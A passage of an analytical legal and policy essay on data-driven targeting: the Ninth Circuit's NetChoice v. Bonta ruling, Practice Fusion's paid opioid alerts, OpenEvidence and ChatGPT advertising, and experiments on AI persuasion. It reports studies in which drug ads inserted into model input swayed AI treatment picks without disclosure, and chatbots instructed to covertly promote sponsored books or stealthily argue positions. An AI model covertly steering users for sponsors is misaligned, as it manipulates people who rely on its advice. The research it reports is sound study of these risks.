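NetChoice sued before the law took effect, and a trial judge blocked all of it in 2023 and again in 2025. On March 12, in a second decision called *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the 2025 order but left the data provisions and the ban on dark patterns blocked because they were probably too vague. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and courts enforce this requirement more strictly when speech is involved.

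California gave examples of plainly detrimental uses, such as connecting a child with an abuser or recommending tobacco or gambling to her. Smith thought these were extreme cases that left the harder ones unresolved, like lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. The provision also referred to "a child", so a company with millions of young users might be liable because one of them reacted badly. The requirement that the company have "reason to know" of the harm did not help, since the company still had to guess which harms counted.

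The state borrowed the phrase "best interests" from family law, where judges use it to decide custody. Smith accepted that it is clear enough there, because a judge studies one child's circumstances. A company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service, without a record of each child's circumstances.

The trial judge had found that NetChoice was unlikely to win its facial free speech challenge to these data provisions, even though she thought strict scrutiny applied to the whole law. The Ninth Circuit did not decide that question. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* therefore argues that California could remove the vague terms and keep the substance, and notes that newer laws in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use them. It correctly points out that "best interests" appears only in the exceptions,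 but deleting the exceptions would make the remaining bans stricter. The legislature would also have to replace "materially detrimental", because it is the core of the first provision.

Ariel Fox Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, described the court's rulings as a potential guide for legislatures. Johnson filed a brief supporting the law for the children's media group Common Sense Media. The parts of the Design Code that the court revived may take longer to have any effect. California agreed to pause enforcement once before, when NetChoice renewed its challenge, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

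The vagueness ruling also matters for laws protecting adults. A law against using data against a customer's interests would raise the same difficulty, since adults' interests vary at least as much as children's. A legislature could avoid it by naming the harms, for example by barring companies from using a person's viewing records to sell diet products. But that law would single out a subject, so it would again face the objection that it is content-based. A law that instead restricted specific data, such as records of what a person watches after midnight, would be equally clear and would leave companies free to advertise anything.

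## Promotion inside doctors' software since 2011

Children are probably the easiest audience for states to protect from targeted messages, and doctors may be the hardest, because Justice Kennedy treated doctors' training as a reason to strike down Vermont's law in *Sorrell*. After that decision, the trade in doctors' prescribing records continued, and drug companies also began to reach doctors through the software they use to write prescriptions.

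### The records after *Sorrell*

Days after *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court vacated the First Circuit's judgment for Maine and told that court to reconsider. New Hampshire's victory was already final, so *Sorrell* did not automatically undo it. But New Hampshire's law allowed and barred much the same uses as Vermont's, so a company prosecuted under it would have had a very strong defense. The main remaining limit on the trade in prescribing data was the American Medical Association's opt-out, now called the Physician Data Restriction Program.

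Any physician can opt out through the program, but those who do nothing stay in the data. Almost 12,000 had opted out by January 2008, and around 2011 MM+M put the number at 28,000, or 4 percent of physicians. Michelle Mello, a Harvard professor, and a co-author suggested in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the AMA's financial interests discouraged it from promoting the program strongly. Peter Carmel, the AMA's president, called such criticism "unfounded speculation" and said the association had sent information to half a million physicians in each of the previous three years. If so, many physicians could have heard of the program, and the low figure may be due more to the default than to a lack of publicity. No later count appears to be public, and the AMA's current description of the program doesn't include one.

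The AMA enforces the program by threatening to withhold its list of doctors from companies that break the rules. IQVIA, the successor to IMS Health, tells doctors in its *California Consumer Privacy Act Notice* that their choices apply to every company that licenses the list, including most drug companies operating in the United States. But the AMA concedes on the program's website, *Physician Data Restriction Program*, that data companies have other sources and could license prescribing data without its list.

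The program also leaves out nurse practitioners and physician associates. World Pharma Today puts their share of American prescription claims at 35 percent, while pharmaphorum's *The rise of NP/PA influence* gives 40.9 percent. Both figures come from POCN, a professional network for the two groups. Its owner, IQVIA, sells help in reaching these clinicians and so has a reason to prefer a high number, but even the lower figure means that the people who write about a third of prescriptions cannot use the opt-out.

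Since 2015 the federal government has published what individual doctors prescribe to patients in Medicare's drug plans. *Opioid prescription patterns among radiation oncologists in the United States*, a study that used the 2016 file, describes how the file lists the drugs and the number of prescriptions and identifies each doctor by a national number, which anyone can match to a name. To protect patients, the government leaves out any drug that a doctor prescribed ten or fewer times in the year.

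The publication of Medicare prescribing data weakens the argument that prescribing is a doctor's private business. But it has not replaced commercial records, because the public file covers one year at a time and omits patients outside Medicare. A drug sales representative who wants to know which doctors stopped prescribing a drug last month would still need to buy commercial data.

### Practice Fusion's paid alerts

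Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. Tens of thousands of clinicians used the software, and the company earned money partly from drug companies that paid for alerts in it. An alert might suggest a test or an assessment based on the record of the patient the doctor was seeing at that moment. In 2020 Practice Fusion admitted that one set of these alerts was an illegal scheme to sell opioids. These details come from the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as accurate.

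The document calls the paying company "Pharma Co. X". Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to making the payments. Purdue's products included extended-release opioids, which release a narcotic slowly over many hours and are highly addictive. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses as the dangers became better known, and Practice Fusion offered its software to counteract this trend. The two companies had earlier discussed an alert that would screen patients for risk of opioid abuse, but did not pursue it.

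Practice Fusion's staff estimated that an alert about pain would bring the client 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times its cost. One employee told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal", and said they would explain the return on investment to the client in person. Practice Fusion also put a research study in the proposal, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, the client agreed to pay $144,600 for an analysis of past data and $815,100 for work on the alerts.

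The client's marketing staff helped design three alerts:

1. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten.
2. The second suggested a longer questionnaire about pain. It appeared if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
3. The third told the doctor to make a treatment plan. It appeared if the patient had scored four or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire.

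If a patient sprained an ankle in March and hurt her back in May, and rated her pain four each time, the two scores would trigger the third alert even though neither injury was chronic. Her doctor would then see a menu of nine options, including physical therapy, surgery, non-opioid painkillers and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". The menu presented all nine equally, although federal guidelines that both companies had reviewed reserved extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken short-acting opioids.

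The alert never named a brand. The client had told Practice Fusion that it held 83 percent of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it could still expect most of the gain from any increase in their use. A rule that covered only advertisements for named drugs would not have applied to the alert.

The alerts ran from July 6, 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, so the client paid less than half a cent for each one. A sales force could not visit doctors at that price or reach them while they were with a patient.

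Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not, according to the Department of Justice. This comparison cannot show how many prescriptions the alerts caused, because patients' pain triggered the alerts. A doctor with many patients in pain would see more alerts and would probably prescribe more opioids anyway. In December 2016 Practice Fusion told its client that doctors were shifting from short-acting to extended-release opioids. It also reported that pain scores fell less often after extended-release opioids than after any other treatment it had compared, though doctors may have given them to the patients in the worst pain. One of the client's lawyers considered pausing the program, but it continued for more than two years.

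Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of about $25.4 million, the forfeiture of nearly $1 million and about $118.6 million in civil settlements, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil settlements also covered claims that the company had misrepresented its software to obtain certification and taken kickbacks for thirteen other sponsored alerts. The company did not admit those claims.

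The settlement did not end sponsored alerts, but an independent organization had to approve each one first. This requirement was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, which let Practice Fusion avoid trial if it met certain conditions. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Vermont later accused the company of violating the agreement, according to the office's announcement, *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*. The company paid a $200,000 fine and accepted eleven more weeks of supervision, EHRIntelligence reported.

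### Why kickback law worked

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully take payment for recommending, or arranging for someone to order, anything that a federal health program may pay for. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that the alert was false or harmed a patient.

A law barring software companies from using patients' records to promote drugs would have faced the objections that defeated Vermont's law in *Sorrell*. It would single out a subject and probably a group of speakers, and its defenders would have to explain why trained doctors could not ignore an alert. Kennedy accepted in *Sorrell* that a law regulating conduct may burden speech incidentally, as a ban on discriminatory hiring does. A ban on paying for recommendations fits that description fairly well, although a recommendation is also speech. Practice Fusion settled, so no court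 ruled on whether the First Amendment protected its alerts.

Doctors also had no reason to think that a drug company had helped write the alerts. Christina Nolan, the U.S. Attorney for Vermont, said the scheme let the company put "its thumb on the scale" while a doctor was deciding on treatment. Nine years earlier, a federal appeals court had accused Vermont of putting its own thumb on the scales by restricting prescribing records. But the detailers who used those records told doctors which company they worked for. A state would have a good argument that an alert concealing its sponsor is misleading and therefore unprotected under the first step of the *Central Hudson* test.

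In 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague that letting a sponsor's money influence clinical decisions had legal implications, unlike a marketing program that displayed a banner. A banner can also change what doctors prescribe, but they can see that it is an advertisement. The Anti-Kickback Statute mainly covers hidden influence, and only in health care. It would not apply to a paid recommendation for shoes, because no federal health program buys them.

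### Software that chooses whom to contact

Practice Fusion's client had to decide in advance which patients would trigger an alert. Drug companies now also use software that recommends which doctor to contact, when, and whether to send a sales representative, an e-mail or an advertisement. The industry calls this "next best action".

In simplified form, such software could estimate the value of a contact as

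*V* = *m*(*y*₁ − *y*₀) − *k*,

where *y*₁ is the number of prescriptions the doctor is expected to write after the contact, *y*₀ is the number without it, *m* is the profit on each prescription and *k* is the cost of the contact. Suppose a doctor would write 4 prescriptions next month if left alone, 4.1 after an e-mail and 4.6 after a visit. If each prescription earns $300, an e-mail costs $1 and a visit costs $200, the e-mail is worth $29 and the visit loses $20. The software would recommend the e-mail. It would recommend nothing for a doctor who will write twenty prescriptions whatever happens, though in 2007 a company that ranked doctors by volume would have sent that doctor a detailer.

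*y*₀ is difficult to estimate because nobody can observe what a contacted doctor would have done without the contact. A company can estimate it by leaving out some doctors at random and comparing the two groups. Otherwise the estimate has the same problem as the studies of detailing, because the software does not choose doctors at random either.

IQVIA sells tools for finding prescribers. According to World Pharma Today, its digital business uses AI to identify nurse practitioners and physician associates whose prescriptions drug marketers overlook because practices bill them under a supervising physician. This may well improve a mailing list, but the claim comes from the seller and does not show that these clinicians prescribe more once found. Drug companies can also pay for messages that appear in record software when something happens in a patient's chart, such as a new diagnosis. No independent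 study appears to have measured how many prescriptions either kind of product adds.

### Advertisements beside an AI's answer

OpenEvidence, a Miami company, offers doctors a free AI search tool that answers medical questions and cites the literature. By May 2026 it had 860,000 verified American clinicians as users and received more than a million questions a day, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature*. eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* reported that drug and device companies pay for short video advertisements selected according to what the doctor is searching for. EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians’ medical search* put the company's advertising revenue at about $150 million a year.

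A doctor's question can be more useful to an advertiser than last month's prescriptions, because the doctor may still be deciding what to prescribe. A study in *JAMA*, the AMA's journal, analyzed 271 million questions that clinicians had asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. About a third concerned treatment and only 14 percent concerned diagnosis, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study. Three of the study's authors worked for the company. The AMA's journals also license their articles to OpenEvidence, so the association earns money from an advertising-supported service for doctors, as it did from the data companies.

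In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) promises that advertisers cannot influence answers and that the systems for answers and advertisements are "fully unconnected". It also says it labels advertisements clearly. The policy allows "contextual advertising" and bans some products, such as tobacco, but does not limit which information about a doctor or question may determine the advertisement.

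That omission matters more as hospitals connect the tool to their record systems. Sutter Health, Mount Sinai and Cedars-Sinai have done so, and they use the version with advertising. At Cedars-Sinai, clinicians can combine the tool's answers with information from a patient's record. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company offered free integration to every American hospital and health system in December 2026. There is no public evidence that patients' records determine which advertisements doctors see.

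Shaun Miller, a Cedars-Sinai executive, told Fierce Healthcare that medical journals have long carried advertising and that OpenEvidence's advertising is a similar model in digital form. The comparison is only partly right, because OpenEvidence shows an advertisement for a heart drug to a doctor who has just asked about heart failure, whereas a printed journal shows every subscriber the same advertisements. EBSCO, which has its own clinical reference business, objects that OpenEvidence's advertisements appear alongside material that can earn doctors continuing education credits.

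*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. They gave twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with or without a labeled drug advertisement before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 35 percent of the time without the advertisement and 47.6 percent with it. Their free-text answers mentioned the advertisement only 29.9 percent of the time. The advertisements did not clearly lead the models to recommend plainly worse drugs, and often moved them from one reasonable treatment to another, which makes the influence hard for a doctor to notice.

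The effect exceeded 20 percentage points for all three of Google's models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, but the three most advanced Anthropic models showed no clear effect, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), another French-language summary. The difference between developers suggests that models can be trained or designed to resist advertising.

These results do not show that OpenEvidence's answers favor its advertisers, because the researchers put the advertisement into the text that the model read, which OpenEvidence promises not to do. If it keeps that promise, the advertisement can influence only the doctor. The researchers did not look at prescriptions, and no independent study appears to have measured whether advertisements beside AI answers change what doctors prescribe.

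The promise also matters legally. If a drug company paid for a favorable answer, the arrangement would look much like Practice Fusion's, and prosecutors could use the same statute when a federal program paid for the drug. A labeled advertisement beside an independent answer is more like the banner. A state that banned advertisements based on doctors' questions would have to distinguish its law from the one struck down in *Sorrell*. It could not use Justice Breyer's argument that the state had required someone to keep the records, because no law requires OpenEvidence to store what doctors ask. A ban on choosing advertisements from patients' records would have better support, since Justice Kennedy cited the federal medical privacy rules as a model.

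These constitutional limits don't apply to a private hospital system, which could require the tool to carry no advertising before connecting it to its records. Daniel Nadler, the founder of OpenEvidence, told Fierce Healthcare that the company was developing an ad-free version for large systems that want one. Small practices may have less bargaining power, so their doctors could still see advertisements after the largest hospitals have paid to remove them.

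## What experiments show about personal data and AI persuasion

Legislatures that want to limit AI targeting will probably cite experiments on AI persuasion. Three claims about AI persuasion are often treated as one: that AI can change what people think or buy, that it persuades better when it tailors a message to facts about the person, and that using records of the person's behavior or choosing the right moment makes the message more persuasive still. A limit on personal data would leave companies free to use persuasive AI without the data, so a state that must show its rule directly advances its aim needs evidence that the data makes a difference. The evidence that AI persuades is strong. Tailoring seems to add a little, unevenly, and researchers have hardly tested behavioral records or timing.

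### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. On average, the AI models raised agreement 9.4 points above that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

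In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and received about eight hours' pay to prepare.

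The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies, which doesn't depend on knowing the listener. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters, who had been coached by then. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

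AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked with AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who talked with canvassers gave 7 pence more. But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

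Shopping is closer to what targeting laws regulate. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20 percent of readers would have picked one by chance.

| How the reader shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
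|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, without labels but told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered sales of the promoted books only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance. That is discouraging for a state that hopes disclosure will protect shoppers. But a ban might be no easier to defend, because readers whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of them who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, but most of those who had wanted it still did.

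### Eight weeks of hints

In these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations so that an AI instructed to persuade always had the chance to do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a natural opening. They built a chatbot, had registered voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight more weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered such an opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

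Studies like this one often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread. The effect size is

*d* = (average of the persuaded group − average of the control group) / standard deviation.

Participants gave their opinions on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.36 points. The open conversation moved the average by 0.49 points (*d* = 0.49 / 1.36 = 0.36). Eight weeks of hints moved it by just under 0.05 points (*d* = 0.034), about a tenth as much. In a ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have won the AI's side about 21 more votes from every 100 people. The hints would have won about one more, a difference that could be due to chance.

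The hints did little partly because they were rare. The chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But people who received the arguments also changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. Although the hints were short, users still noticed something. They rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

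People may also avoid AI that openly tries to persuade them. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. In both countries, people found outreach less acceptable when it was meant to persuade, and also when a chatbot conducted it. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate how much the same AI could persuade people who are free to ignore it.

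### How much tailoring adds

The large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring AI persuasion to each participant. The researchers put the participant's first rating, and their written reasons for it, into the AI's instructions. They trained some models on earlier conversations, along with those participants' answers and nine further facts about them, including age, gender and party. They also trained a second model that used this information to pick, from several draft replies, the one most likely to persuade the participant.

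The three methods together added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Other changes to the AI added much more.

| Change to the AI | Added points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Facts about the person, average of three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (projected) | 1.59 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence, compared with simply being persuasive | 2.29 |
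| A second model that picks the most persuasive draft, without facts about the person (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

Using personal facts made the messages about half a point more persuasive, roughly a twentieth of the average effect. A state would struggle to argue from that figure that limiting the use of such facts would reduce harm "to a material degree", as *Edenfield* requires. The figure would not help a company much either, because losing that half point would hardly silence it.

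One reason for the small gain may be that people reveal information about themselves as they talk. Someone who writes that she opposes a tax because her parents own a farm has given the AI more useful information than her age and party would. A law about stored profiles would not affect what the AI learns this way.

A smaller experiment seemed to find a much larger gain. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and gave some debaters demographic facts about their opponent. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that its opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81.7 percent higher than in debates between two people who didn't have them. The figure was 81.2 percent in the published version, which had 900 participants, according to *Successive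 Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026).

An 81.2 percent increase in odds would raise a 50 percent chance to 64.4 percent, because odds of 1 to 1 become 1.812 to 1, and 1.812 / 2.812 is 0.644. The figure compares an AI that had personal facts with people who did not, so it combines the effect of the facts with the effect of using AI. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.3 percent, which could have been due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.213 gives a rough estimate for the facts alone, an increase in odds of about 50 percent, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 60 percent.

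Even that estimate is imprecise, because there were only 150 debates in each condition. The plausible range for the 81.7 percent figure was 26 to 161 percent. Human debaters who received the facts did no better than those without them, and may have done worse. The British result deserves more weight because it comes from far more people and compares AI with AI, but it does not rule out larger gains in some settings.

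Personal data might help in advertising, since an advertisement has to interest a reader who has said nothing. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 400 people saw advertisements written for particular personality traits, some by AI and some by human experts. The two were about equally popular, at 51.1 percent for AI and 48.9 percent for the experts. In the second, 800 people saw advertisements that used general appeals such as authority or scarcity, and they preferred the AI's versions 59.1 percent of the time.

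These figures compare AI with human writers at each task and provide little evidence about whether tailoring works. Meguellati and colleagues, however, cite four studies from 2024 in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles outperformed unmatched messages. They also cite work that found only modest gains over a good general message.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested targeted donation appeals. Each participant saw six social media posts for cancer charities and could share a ten-cent bonus among the charities. AI or human writers had aimed some posts at the participant's own group, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Other posts were generic or aimed at a very different group.

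In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, a tailored post received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average and a generic one 11.1 percent. The second experiment used the same AI posts but new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves, so some of the gain may have come from the new posts. Readers in the second experiment rated the AI's tailored and generic posts almost identically for persuasiveness, at 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale, and its wrongly tailored posts at 4.55.

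Bad personal data can make a message less persuasive than using no data. A study that compares well-matched messages only with mismatched ones will therefore exaggerate what personal data adds.

### Tests with records of behavior

Most of these experiments gave the AI a person's survey answers, such as their age, politics or opinion on the issue. Drug sales representatives in Vermont had months of a doctor's prescribing records. Very few experiments have given AI comparable data, and those few are small or measure something other than persuasion.

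The closest test took place on Reddit, in a forum where people post an opinion and give an award to any commenter who changes their mind. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers posted AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling the forum's users. The AI wrote some comments from the post alone. For others, it also used the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model inferred from their last 100 posts and comments.

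The tailored comments won the award 18.0 percent of the time and the generic ones 16.8 percent, against 2.7 percent for comments by ordinary users. The study analyzed 478 posts, divided among three kinds of AI comment. If the groups were about equal in size, the gap between tailored and generic comments was about two posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* described the personalized AI as the most persuasive. It did have the highest raw success rate, but its lead over the generic AI could easily be chance.

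The researchers also used the records crudely, reducing each person's history to five demographic facts, so the AI could not mention that the writer had recently lost a job or changed sides on a related question. The experiment's models date from 2024. Current ones might infer more from such a history, but no experiment appears to have tested that.

A chatbot's memory is another kind of behavioral record. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot on five consecutive days about their relationships. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long survey, and the third had no personal information. Users could tell that the personalized versions had more information about them, but they did not feel closer to those versions than to the third, or accept more bad suggestions from them in a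 test on the last day.

After the first day, people using either personalized version were less inclined to follow its advice than people using the plain one. The memory version had no memories yet, so the likely cause is the instructions to personalize, which both versions shared. Two later results hint that memory matters. Users of the memory version accepted somewhat more plausible suggestions in the final test, and the amount they disclosed grew faster from day to day. The researchers had not planned either analysis as a main test, so both findings need repeating. If the disclosure finding holds, a chatbot that remembers people will also collect more data about them. But this chatbot gave advice and had no position or product to promote, so the study provides little evidence about selling.

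The largest apparent gain came from the smallest experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 people wore virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the chatbot secretly or openly received the measurements and adjusted its tone to them. Opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale in those conversations than in the other two. People moved at least one point toward its side in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

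That gain is far larger than any in the British study, but its plausible range runs from 0.06 points to 1.07, and small experiments that find an effect often overstate it. Only the chatbot with the measurements was told to infer the person's state, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the instructions. It does suggest that live signals from a person's body deserve a larger test more than demographic facts do. A legislature could cite the experiment as a reason for concern, but not as proof that a ban would work.

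### Choosing whom to address, and when

Experiments on persuasion leave out targeting, one of the main uses of behavioral data. Researchers decide at random who receives a message, so a study cannot show what a seller gains by finding the right people. Suppose a shop advertises running shoes to 1,000 people, of whom 50 run, and one runner in ten buys a pair. The shop sells five pairs. If purchase records let it pick 1,000 people of whom 500 run, the same advertisement sells 50 pairs. Sales are ten times higher, even though the advertisement is no more persuasive to each runner.

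Records could be very valuable to a seller even if tailoring adds almost nothing, so a state defending its law has only weak evidence of manipulation in a company's willingness to pay for data. The company may only be using the data to avoid advertising products to people who don't want them. The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues did not measure the gain from better matching because it chose the sponsored books at random. A real seller could match the books to the reader, and might then sell more while giving readers something they liked better.

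None of these experiments compared a message sent at a chosen moment with the same message sent at a random one. The covert chatbot came closest because it waited for a suitable topic, but no comparison group heard the same arguments at other times. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure, among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the seven days before it. An argument may work better shortly before a decision, but people who talked about the economy that day may also have differed from the rest, and Velez and colleagues warn against interpreting these figures as causal.

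A better test would divide shoppers at random into four groups and use the same AI for all of them:

1. A generic message at a random time.
2. A generic message at a time chosen from the person's records.
3. A message tailored from the records, at a random time.
4. A tailored message at the chosen time.

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of timing, and comparing groups 1 and 3 would show the effect of tailoring. Results from group 4 would show whether timing and tailoring together have a larger effect than their separate effects would predict. To measure the effect of targeting, the researchers would also have to use the records to choose the audience for some messages and compare the results with those for a random audience.

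Such a study would have to be large. As a rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16 / *d*² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. That is about 120 people per group for the effect of the open conversation about basic income and nearly 14,000 for an effect as small as that of the covert hints, although measuring people's opinions beforehand can reduce the number considerably. Companies with millions of customers could easily run the test and may already have done so, but a state would probably need a subpoena or a reporting law to see the results.

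Successful persuasion is not itself a harm under *Sorrell*, so the researchers would also need to count returned goods, unpaid debts or gambling losses in each group.

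## Advertising drawn from conversations with chatbots

Chatbot companies hold the kind of behavioral records that most persuasion experiments lacked, and since late 2025 two of the largest have used those records to choose advertisements. Meta (2025), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that from December 16 of that year it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalize the advertisements and posts they see. More than a billion people used its assistant, Meta AI, every month. Meta treats a chat much like a "like" on a page, so in its example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots.

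OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertising service covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The advertisements are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults who use the free version or the cheap Go subscription.

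### From a question to an advertisement

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT which dishwasher would fit a small kitchen. Over several messages he adds that he rents, has $400 to spend and will move next summer, and that his wife would rather keep washing by hand. A language model infers what he wants from the whole exchange (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). OpenAI's system then writes its own queries and matches advertisements to them. Advertisers cannot see those queries (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*).

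Advertisers can supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their products might be relevant. They then compete in what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. The guide does not give the formula, but in a common form of such auctions each advertisement gets a score

*S* = *b* · *r*,

where *b* is the bid for a click and *r* is the estimated relevance. The highest score wins, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. If a maker of countertop dishwashers bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, it scores 2.7. A kitchen fitter who bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4 scores 2.0. The dishwasher maker wins and pays 2.0 / 0.9, or about $2.22. The fitter offered more money but lost because the man rents his home, a fact he mentioned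 only in conversation.

OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that advertisers can also upload lists of customers or prospects, identified by email address, phone number or Android advertising ID, and limit a campaign to the people on them. Joseph Cox of 404 Media wrote in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that most users probably did not know this (Cox, 2026). OpenAI recommends lists of at least 100,000 people and does not show advertisers whom it matched, so an advertiser cannot easily target one person.

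A third source of data is code from OpenAI that companies advertising on ChatGPT can install on their own websites. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) reports that this code sends OpenAI an identifier tied to the visitor's ChatGPT account and details of the pages and products the visitor viewed. Buchodi, a security researcher, observed the code of 936 advertisers. This is good evidence that OpenAI can link shopping on those sites to an account, but not that it uses the link to choose advertisements.

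### Exclusions and opt-outs

| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that inform advertisements | Voice and text exchanges with its AI features | The current chat; also past chats and saved memories if personalization is on |
| Exclusions | Does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show advertisements | Does not place advertisements in conversations about, for example, personal health, politics, grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship |
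| What a user can do | Adjust advertising preferences; keep accounts unlinked | Turn off personalization; delete advertising data; use temporary chats; pay for an ad-free plan or accept fewer free messages |

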